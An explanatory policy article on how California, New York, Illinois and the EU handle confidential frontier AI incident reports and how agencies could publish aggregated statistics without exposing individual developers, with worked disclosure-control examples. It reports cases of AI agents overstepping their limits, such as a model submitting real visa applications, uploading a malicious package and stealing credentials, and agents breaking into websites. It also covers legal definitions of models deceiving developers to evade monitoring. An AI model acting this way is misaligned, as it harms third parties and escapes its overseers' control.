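# Publishing anonymized, aggregated statistics from confidential AI incident reports and risk assessments

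## What regulators receive and what the law lets them publish

Much of the evidence about the dangers of the most capable AI models stays inside the few companies that train them. Since January 2026, California has required these companies to report certain serious incidents confidentially to a state agency, and the largest must also send it summaries of their own risk assessments. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws, and the European Union has its own reporting requirement. The public does not see the individual reports, but agencies in the three states must produce annual reports with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents, which means totals and similar figures without company names. California's first is due on 1 January 2027.

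Statistical offices have long published combined figures from confidential company reports, usually about industries with many firms. Doing this for AI is harder because there may be fewer than ten firms. A total for so few firms can reveal one company's figure, and a total vague enough to prevent that may be of little use.

Such figures could be useful to the scientists who write international assessments of AI, which review its capabilities and risks for many governments at once. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. These scientists need evidence they can read and cite, and they have complained of how little there is. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that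 became the state's law, quotes the report's warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the California law, describes the law as an attempt to ease this dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks.

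Much can stay private even when a company cooperates with outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and offers three kinds of measurement from inside the company. These measurements cover one firm, on topics it chose. A regulator that receives reports from every covered firm could in principle publish broader statistics.

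### Who files, and what counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must also submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments.

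A *critical safety incident* is any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model what it is), or their modification or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

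"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

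The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analyzed in July 2025 covered more incidents. It counted theft of model weights whether or not anyone was hurt, loss of control if it damaged property, and deception even if it was not shown to increase catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed all three before passage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four incident types now require actual harm. They conclude that even the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models in internal testing was arguably not reportable.

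An *internal-use risk assessment* is a developer's own assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, before or apart from any public release. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries may be hard to pool, because developers on different schedules will cover different periods and a developer has to report only if it has done an assessment. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess internal-use risk, but it sets no minimum content for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty rewards a company for assessing less often or less rigorously.

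### California's section 22757.13

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, governs what happens to these documents. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives them through an online portal, which members of the public can also use. The agency describes the portal in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

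An incident report has four required items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list has no field for how the developer found the problem, how long it went unnoticed, how severe it was or what fixed it. Arnold and Llerena list many such questions about the Hugging Face breach and doubt that reports this sparse would contain the answers. From the required items alone, Cal OES can count incidents by date, by legal type and by whether they involved internal use. Any other statistic has to come from free text that each developer words as it likes.

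The developer must file a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend a report when it learns more. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public.

Incident reports, internal-use assessments, and employee reports made under the law's whistleblower provisions are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets journalists and others demand government documents. Cal OES must also restrict access to the internal-use assessments to staff "with a specific need to know the information."

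Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the previous report. An incident that a developer reports in December and the agency reviews in January belongs to the later report, so the yearly totals may not match the years in which incidents happened. Cal OES may also review reports from the public, so a total could mix developers' own filings with outsiders' allegations unless the agency separates them.

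Four grounds oblige Cal OES to leave information out. It may not include anything that would compromise

- a frontier developer's trade secrets,
- a frontier developer's cybersecurity,
- public safety, or
- the national security of the United States.

The annual report must also omit anything that another federal or state law prohibits. Cal OES cannot publish a trade secret even if the public interest in doing so seems strong. Embarrassment and a falling share price are not grounds for omission, so a company that objects to a figure has to argue that it compromises one of the protected interests or that it is not anonymized and aggregated. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts one of its own published safety documents to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, but section 22757.13 does not require Cal OES to do the same when it leaves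 something out of the annual report.

The required report covers only incidents. Nothing in the section directs Cal OES to publish figures from the internal-use risk assessments, which is a real loss because a summary that arrives every quarter is likely to contain more information than a rare incident report. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to post these assessments on their own websites, with redactions, but the enacted law replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. The records exemption doesn't bar the agency from publishing statistics on its own initiative, since it only stops outsiders from compelling disclosure. The need-to-know rule is a more serious obstacle. It would probably allow a bare count of summaries received, but whether it would allow a tally of what developers concluded in them is much less certain.

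Incidents could also drop out of California's count. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then comply by following that instead. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so if Cal OES made such a designation without arranging to receive copies, its totals would fall even if just as many incidents occurred.

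Cal OES must send the annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. The section does not separately require the agency to publish it, but the agency's past practice suggests that it will. Its *Reports to the Legislature* page lists several years of reports, on subjects from earthquake warning to school cybersecurity, and the state's register of mandated reports has a column for a web link. As of August 2026, neither listed a published frontier AI report. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the register entry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

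### Aggregated and anonymized

SB 53 has a long list of definitions, and neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated" is on it. The words mean different things.

Aggregating means computing one figure over several firms. Suppose developers report seven incidents in a year, four of them tied to internal use, and Cal OES publishes only those two totals. Anonymizing means removing names and other details so that nobody can reasonably identify the firm. Suppose Cal OES takes a single report, removes the company, the model and the exact date, and publishes the rest: "In the spring, a developer found that a model had disabled part of its monitoring." The result is anonymized as long as no reader can tell whose model it was, but it isn't aggregated, because it covers only one firm.

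Aggregation and anonymization can each fail where the other succeeds. If all seven incidents in a total came from one company, the total is that company's own figure, and a reader who knows this learns the figure exactly. If newspapers covered a monitoring failure in April, readers can identify the company from a description that omits its name.

The statute joins "anonymized" and "aggregated" with "and", so what the report may contain depends on how Cal OES reads the phrase. On a strict reading, every item must be both, which rules out descriptions of single incidents, even anonymized ones. On a looser reading, the report may contain some totals and some anonymized accounts of single incidents. The strict reading fits the wording better, but it would leave very little to publish in a year with two incidents. Even under the looser reading, as CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect,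 readers may learn more about whether AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models pose the threat.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, as Arnold and Llerena observe, and their incident reports have the same four items. The states differ in the reporting deadline, the agency and the contents of the annual report. New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips's *New York Governor Signs Sweeping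 AI Safety Law*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
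| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Permitted contents | Anonymized and aggregated incident information | The same, plus anything the office deems relevant to frontier model safety, proposed changes to the law, and relevant developments | The same as New York |
| Who receives the annual report | Legislature and Governor | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees | General Assembly and Governor |

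All three states have the same grounds for leaving information out. The important difference is the second item in New York's and Illinois's lists, "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety" in New York's wording. Because this item is not limited to incidents, it gives both agencies a plausible legal basis for publishing pooled findings from internal-use risk assessments. California's section provides no such basis. But the New York and Illinois agencies must still protect the assessments from unauthorized access, and nobody will know how either agency interprets the clause until the first reports appear.

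New York also requires a developer that complies through a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it files with the federal authority. The Illinois act lets developers comply through a federal route but doesn't require them to send the state copies.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of "serious incident" is also broader than the American one. It covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical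 infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline and requires only that companies report "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the schedule: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. So the AI Office should have a running history of each incident, while Cal OES may have one short statement and perhaps an amendment.

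Information that companies supply under Article 55 is covered by the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The Commission and national authorities must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in carrying out the Act, and in particular protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may still issue warnings and exchange information with each other and with some authorities outside the Union.

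Neither article provides for publishing aggregate statistics. Europe has no equivalent of the annual "anonymized and aggregated" report, and the AI Office has no deadline for telling the public how many serious incidents it knows of. It could probably publish that figure anyway. Article 78 protects the information that companies submit, and a total arguably discloses none of it if readers can't recover any company's information from it. But this argument relies on the law's silence, and a cautious official with no duty to publish has good reason not to act on it.

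### How many developers

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many of them California's law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates about five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches 10²⁶ operations, in which case the law would cover almost nobody. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, contradicts this, saying that OpenAI and xAI were by then the only two companies publicly known to have trained models above the bill's threshold. The estimate of five to eight therefore rests partly on guesses about training runs that companies do not disclose.

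In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. "Most" allows for exceptions, and in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov thought the wording was consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above that threshold.

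A company is a frontier developer if it has even one model above the computing threshold. But it only has to report incidents involving its *frontier models*; for smaller models, SB 53 encourages reports but doesn't require them. The law can therefore cover a company without requiring it to report incidents involving some of its leading products. That gap will widen as developers get more from less computing power, unless the threshold changes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it. The Governor of California has since backed recommendations to expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

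Lists from the other two states, New York and Illinois, will establish how many large frontier developers operate there. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), these companies must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. Illinois has the same rule, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The lists will omit frontier developers below the revenue threshold, even though those companies must also report incidents. Anyone reading an annual report will be able to use the lists to see which large developers could be behind its figures. Until the lists appear, the best available estimate is five to eight large developers, and the number of companies with an incident to report in any given year is likely to be smaller.

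## Deciding whom to protect and from whom

Before an agency can judge whether a figure is safe to publish, it must choose the *protected unit*, the entity about which readers must not learn anything confidential. For AI incident statistics, the two obvious candidates are the incident and the company that reported it. The company is the better choice because it bears the consequences of exposure and can account for many incidents.

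*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the model submitted 20 visa applications, 19 in August and one in May.

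Suppose an agency logs each application as an incident and publishes any total of five or more incidents. It publishes "20 incidents involving government websites". The total is four times the minimum, but Anthropic reported all 20 incidents, so the agency has published one company's data. A rule requiring several *contributors* (companies whose reports the figure counts) would have prevented this.

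A rule that counts reports is also easy to manipulate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone could file carefully crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. Under the five-incident rule, a company could file four trivial reports of one type. If the agency then published a total of five, the company would know that someone else had reported one. Members of the public can also use California's portal, so the agency should count only developers it has verified, and count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one developer.

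The victims of an incident may need protection as well as the developer. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of three break-ins by its models to protect the organizations affected, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An annual report that gave a victim's industry and location could expose the victim even if nobody identified the developer. The agency can usually avoid this by leaving out details about victims.

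### What a reader can learn

*Statistical disclosure control* (Hundepool and de Wolf, 2011), a manual from the Dutch national statistics office, describes a breach of confidentiality as a reader recognizing someone in the data and then learning something more about them. Statisticians distinguish several ways this can happen.

*Identity disclosure* means linking an anonymous entry to a particular company. If an entry described a model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, many readers would recognize one of the incidents Anthropic published in July 2026. This does little damage unless the entry adds something that wasn't already public, such as how long the company took to notice the incident.

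*Attribute disclosure* means learning a fact about a company, with or without finding its entry. The *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) notes that it often comes from an empty cell in a table. Suppose a table divides incidents into those that involved internal use and those that did not, and the second group is empty. Anyone who knows that a company filed a report then knows that all the incidents it reported involved internal use.

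*Inferential disclosure* means estimating a company's figure with high confidence from a statistical relationship. Suppose an agency publishes that developers had about two incidents per million hours of internal work by AI agents. If a developer has disclosed its hours, readers can estimate its incidents. Elliot and colleagues explain that statistical offices generally accept this risk, because the purpose of statistics is to support inferences and because a general relationship is often a poor guide to any individual. The second reason is weaker when the relationship comes from six companies, since each one affects it heavily.

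*Group disclosure* happens when a figure shows that all or nearly all members of a group share a trait. Cox, in *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality*, gives the example of a group of 100 in which 90 fall into one category. A rule that flags only counts below five would miss this, although a reader can assign the trait to any member with 90 percent confidence. For AI, the figure might be "five of six developers concluded that their models could evade monitoring". An outsider who assumes this of any one developer has a five in six chance of being right. The sixth developer, knowing that it is the exception, learns the conclusion of all five competitors for certain.

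A total of zero is also a group disclosure. "No developer reported a loss of control" reveals that each individual developer reported none. Cox notes that statistical offices usually treat zeros as harmless, partly because readers often know them in advance. Readers of AI incident statistics often won't know them in advance. A zero usually makes the companies look good, but it can look bad for a company whose incident is already public. If an agency published zero for a year in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, readers would learn that OpenAI had not reported the breach, perhaps because the law did not require it to.

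Agencies should probably publish zeros anyway. A zero is one of the few clear findings an agency can publish about such a small industry, and Hundepool and de Wolf say that statistical offices protect groups mainly when the information could harm their members. But the agency should decide whether to publish zeros before it sees the numbers. If it publishes only the zeros that flatter companies, readers will learn to infer that a missing figure is an unflattering zero.

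### Who might identify a company

Statisticians call a reader who tries to identify someone in published data an *intruder*, even though the reader may only be doing arithmetic. Some intruders want to know about a particular company. Others start with an unusual entry and look for any company that fits, which Cox calls a fishing expedition.

| Reader | What the reader already knows | What the reader can do |
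|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Its own reports | Subtract them from the total |
| Two rivals together | Both companies' reports | Subtract both; if there were three contributors, learn the third's figure exactly |
| A journalist | Public incidents and their dates, and perhaps sources inside companies | Match an entry to a public incident, then ask the company about it |
| A current or former employee | What happened inside one or more companies | Recognize an entry from very little detail, or notice that an incident is missing |
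| An investor | Financial filings, product launches and news | Trade on a match that is only probable |
| A foreign intelligence service | Possibly stolen documents and private sources | Combine them with the published figures in secret |

Suppose company A reports four incidents, B reports two and C reports one. When the agency publishes the total of seven, A can work out that B and C had three between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly. B could also do this without A's cooperation, because an employee who moves from A to B may bring A's figure along. A fourth company that reported no incidents learns that its competitors had all seven.

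Different readers need different degrees of certainty. A newspaper will want confirmation before it names a company, while an investor can profit from a guess that is right 70 percent of the time. So an agency that asks only whether a reader could prove which company was involved will miss some of the harm.

All of them will be able to identify most of the possible contributors from the New York and Illinois lists of large developers. Elliot and colleagues observe that disclosure is easier when an intruder knows who took part, which a statistical office can often keep secret for an ordinary survey.

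### Incidents that are already public

The most useful *side information* (what a reader already knows and can combine with a published figure) may come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI released a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, along with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page had 19. Most of those incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In its July post about the three break-ins, Anthropic named two of the models and the outside firm that ran the test environment, and said when it found the incidents.

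Government officials and outside testers can disclose details that companies leave out. Anthropic confirmed several incidents in October but gave no details about some of the government agencies involved. A State Department official provided the count of visa applications. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

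A company cannot count on keeping an incident secret by staying silent, either. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki because the case resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Independent researchers exposed it anyway. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that they then found traces elsewhere, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that had logged tens of thousands of requests from the agents. The researchers had no government report to start from, and could have used an official entry giving the month and type of incident to work out where to look.

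### Matching an entry to a company

Suppose an agency publishes this line, with no company name:

> June 2026; unauthorized action on an outside system; internal use.

A journalist begins with the five to eight developers that the law is thought to cover and searches for public incidents in June. OpenAI has several. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model under test spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Anthropic's incidents are reported for April, May, July and August, although Anthropic did not date all of them. If the journalist finds no June incident at any other developer, the line points to OpenAI.

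How strongly it does so depends on what companies actually report. Take six developers, and treat OpenAI's June incidents as one. Suppose each of the other five had a 10 percent chance of reporting a matching June incident that it never made public, and the journalist thinks it 80 percent likely that OpenAI reported its own. Given that exactly one line appeared, the probability that it is OpenAI's is

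(0.8 × 0.9⁵) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.88.

The first term is the chance that OpenAI reported and nobody else did. The second is the chance that OpenAI did not report and exactly one other company did. These inputs are invented. If the journalist instead puts the chance that OpenAI reported at only 30 percent, because the law requires companies to report so few incidents, the answer falls to about 0.44. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident therefore happens to give companies some anonymity, and they would lose part of it if the state required them to report more incidents.

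A confident match can also be wrong. The line might describe an incident at a company that has published nothing, and the journalist would then blame OpenAI because it disclosed more. The agency can't easily correct the mistake, since ruling out one company narrows the search for the right one. The risk of being wrongly blamed gives developers a reason to publish less about their own incidents.

Correctly matching a published statistic to an incident can reveal something new even if the incident is already well known. Readers would learn that OpenAI had reported it to the state, and might infer that the company's lawyers believed it met the legal definition. For an incident of deception, that definition includes a materially increased catastrophic risk.

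### Why removing names does little

With eight candidate companies, three yes-or-no facts can be enough to identify the right one if each fact rules out half of those that remain. In an industry of 8,000 companies, the same three facts would leave 1,000. A reader can look up such facts, including whether a developer lets the public download its models, runs its own data centers, or sells mainly to businesses. A quotation from the model might be enough on its own to identify the company.

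Hundepool and de Wolf give the example of a record that describes a mayor in Amsterdam, which identifies the person without a name because Amsterdam has only one mayor. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized incident reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. This is good advice, but there are so few developers that even a broad category may contain only one developer.

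SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", so an agency's interpretation of the term also matters. Elliot and colleagues define an anonymized record as one "from which direct identifiers have been removed". Cal OES could meet that definition by deleting the company names. In their entry for risky data, they set a stricter test, which considers every means a third party might reasonably use to identify the unit. Only the stricter test would protect a frontier developer, because a third party could use a list of eight names and a search engine to identify it.

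The same difficulty affects voluntary sharing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, includes two that companies shared anonymously while taking part in an assessment in early 2026. Anyone who knows which companies took part can narrow the source of each case to a short list.

### Harm to the company and harm to the public

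If readers identify a company, rivals may learn its trade secrets, customers may leave, and members of Congress may demand answers, as they did in a letter from Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic about its security incidents. The company may also face lawsuits. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

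Published information can damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits only if readers can connect it to the company. The agency can prevent this by combining enough companies' reports or by withholding the figure. Trade secrets need more care, because a description of an unusual training method helps a rival even if the rival doesn't know who invented it. To protect them, the agency also has to remove the technical detail.

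Removing the company's name often doesn't prevent harm to the public. The malicious package that Anthropic's model uploaded ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose malware scanner apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install, and the model stole the company's credentials through it. Anyone who read about that weakness before the company fixed it could have used it, even if the account named nobody. Pooled findings can also help attackers. For example, attackers who read that "no developer's monitoring detected this technique" would know which technique to try, even though the statement identifies no company.

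For this kind of harm, the agency should warn those affected, leave out the method and, if necessary, wait until they have fixed the weakness. Anthropic did some of this in July, when it notified the affected organizations three days before publishing, though it had not managed to reach one of them. Waiting protects the developer much less, because a plaintiff can still use a report about a weakness repaired a year ago.

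SB 53's grounds for leaving information out cover both kinds of harm, but not damage to reputation or exposure to lawsuits. A company's main protection against those is the requirement that the information be anonymized and aggregated. The agency also has reason to take that requirement seriously, because it depends on companies to describe their failures in free text. A company that expects readers to identify it can write very little and still meet the law's demand for a "short and plain statement".

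## Testing whether a figure is safe to release

An agency that has decided to protect companies needs a way to tell whether a particular figure would expose one of them. Statistical offices mostly use three tests, which need only simple arithmetic on the confidential numbers that add up to a published total. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), gives the formulas.

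Suppose five developers, A to E, report 20 incidents in a year, and each incident involves either deceptive behavior or loss of control.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behavior | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All incidents | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The agency sees the whole table but wants to publish only the right-hand column. Each number in that column is a *cell*.

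The agency should check this table with the tests that statistical offices apply to business data such as sales, because it is protecting companies, and A's 12 incidents are a confidential amount that belongs to A, much as its revenue would be. The table looks like a table of counts, such as the number of unemployed people in a region. Offices often check such tables only for small numbers, which is not enough here.

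### The threshold rule

Under a threshold rule, the agency publishes a cell only if at least a set number of companies, usually three, contributed to it. With one contributor, the total is that company's figure. With two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Only A and B reported any loss of control, so if the agency published the total of 6, B could subtract its own 2 and learn that A had 4. With a third contributor, B could learn only the sum of the other two companies' figures.

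Merola points out in *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* that this inference depends on knowing how many companies contributed. If B doesn't know, it learns that its competitors had four loss-of-control incidents in total, but not that A had all four. The agency shouldn't rely on B not knowing when B has only a few competitors and follows the news about all of them.

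Three contributors are not enough if two of them share their figures, so an agency might want a higher minimum. *Magnitude tabular data* advises against raising it in most cases, because an office rarely knows how many figures an intruder might hold. It gives the example of a cell with 100 companies, 99 of which publish their figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone could subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last one, but an office can't sensibly require more than 100 contributors for every cell. In *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, guidance for Ireland's statistics office, however, Linehan and Dineen say that business statisticians often cite a minimum of five. That minimum would block almost all statistics about frontier AI, since even the 20 incidents in the invented case come from only four companies.

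Cox criticizes threshold rules more fundamentally. Offices adopted them decades ago, when staff prepared tables by hand and worried mainly about readers searching for disclosures without a particular target. The rules protect much less against a reader who already has a particular company in mind. Cox argues that, for that reader, the risk depends on the share of the group that has some trait, and a small number can be harmless. If two members of a group of 100 have the trait, a reader who attributes it to any given member would be right only 2 percent of the time, yet a rule that withholds counts below five would withhold the figure.

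With the five developers, too, a minimum of three would stop the agency from publishing "two of five developers reported a loss of control" but let it publish "four of five developers reported deceptive behavior", which reveals more. Someone who guessed that a particular developer had reported the problem would be right 40 percent of the time for loss of control and 80 percent of the time for deceptive behavior.

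Cox wrote in 2011 that offices tended to ignore this problem, but at least one had a partial remedy. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* describes what 14 US agencies did as of 2004. It reports that the National Center for Health Statistics did not allow a table in which all the cases in a row or column fell into one cell. This rule blocks a table if all five cases in a row are in one cell, but does not block it if only four of the five are.

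### The dominance rule

A threshold rule also does not account for how unequal the contributors are. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99 percent of the sales. The region's total sales figure passes a typical threshold, but it is a very good estimate of the large company's sales.

A dominance rule deals with this. Call the total X and the companies' figures x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. Under an (n, k) dominance rule, the agency withholds the cell if the n largest figures make up more than k percent of the total:

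x₁ + … + xₙ > (k ÷ 100) × X.

The US Economic Research Service, which publishes agricultural statistics, required every company's share to be below 60 percent. Company A has exactly 60 percent of the 20 incidents, so the total would fail. The count of 14 deceptive-behavior incidents would pass, because A's share of them is 57 percent.

A rule that checks only the largest company's share can miss cases where the second-largest company could closely estimate the largest company's figure. Suppose a total is 100,000 and the two largest figures are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest company has only half the total, so the cell passes a 90 percent limit. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 and learn that the largest has at most 51,000, which is only 2 percent above the true figure. A rule that limits the combined share of the two largest companies would catch this. Linehan and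 Dineen give (2, 80) as a common choice. Under that rule, the agency would withhold the figure of 20, because A and B account for 85 percent of it, and publish the figure of 14, because they account for 79 percent.

An agency that collects data from few companies can't simply borrow these parameters from a larger industry. Merola reports that offices commonly add up the two or three largest figures in a cell and limit their combined share to between 60 and 80 percent of the total. If four companies contribute to a cell, the three largest always account for at least 75 percent of its total. A (3, 70) rule would therefore withhold every such cell, even one in which all four companies reported the same number.

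### The p-percent rule

The p-percent rule considers how closely a competitor could estimate a company's figure from the published total. Suppose the agency publishes the total of 20. B subtracts its own 5 and knows that A reported at most 15. A reported 12, so B's estimate is 3 too high, or 25 percent. C and D, the smaller companies, reported those 3 incidents, which keep B from knowing A's figure.

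In general, the second-largest company estimates the largest company's figure as X − x₂, and its error is X − x₂ − x₁. The agency withholds the cell if that error is less than p percent of the largest figure:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁.

The rule considers only this pair because no other single contributor can make a closer estimate. C could work out that A reported at most 18, which is 50 percent above A's actual figure. A could work out that B reported at most 8, which is 60 percent above B's. If A is safe from B, every company is at least as safe from every other, provided that nobody shares figures or has outside information.

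When p is 10, B's error on the total must be at least 1.2 incidents. The error is 3, so the agency can publish the total of 20. For deceptive behavior, the error is also 3, which is above the required minimum of 0.8, so that figure passes too. Only A and B contributed to the loss of control figure, so the error is zero and the cell fails. The table shows how the results change under different rules.

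| Rule | All incidents (20) | Deceptive behavior (14) | Loss of control (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Publish (4) | Publish (4) | Withhold (2) |
| p = 10 | Publish (3 against 1.2) | Publish (3 against 0.8) | Withhold (0 against 0.4) |
| p = 30 | Withhold (3 against 3.6) | Publish (3 against 2.4) | Withhold (0 against 1.2) |
| (2, 80) dominance | Withhold (85%) | Publish (79%) | Withhold (100%) |

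With p at 30, the agency can publish the 14 but not the larger total that contains it, because the six loss-of-control incidents increase A's figure without adding any incidents from the smaller companies that would hide it.

This can happen only because the loss-of-control cell is itself unsafe. Under all these rules, a combination of safe cells is always safe, a property statisticians call *subadditivity*. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Recommended Practices For Federal Agencies* advises agencies to use only rules with this property. A safe total can still contain unsafe cells, so an agency has to test each part too. It also can't publish the 20 and the 14 and leave out the 6, because readers could find the 6 by subtraction.

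### How the rules relate

A (2, k) dominance rule is closer to the p-percent rule than it looks. With a little rearrangement, it tells the agency to withhold a cell when

X − x₁ − x₂ < ((100 − k) ÷ 100) × X.

The left side is again B's error in estimating A's figure. The dominance rule compares that error with the total, while the p-percent rule compares it with A's figure. Statisticians convert one rule into the other with k = 100 × 100 ÷ (100 + p), so p = 25 corresponds to k = 80.

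Linehan and Dineen say that these two settings should produce equivalent results, but the 20 incidents are a counterexample. B's error is 3, which is exactly 25 percent of A's 12, so the total just passes the p-percent rule. But the total fails the dominance rule, because 20 percent of 20 is 4 and B's error is less than that.

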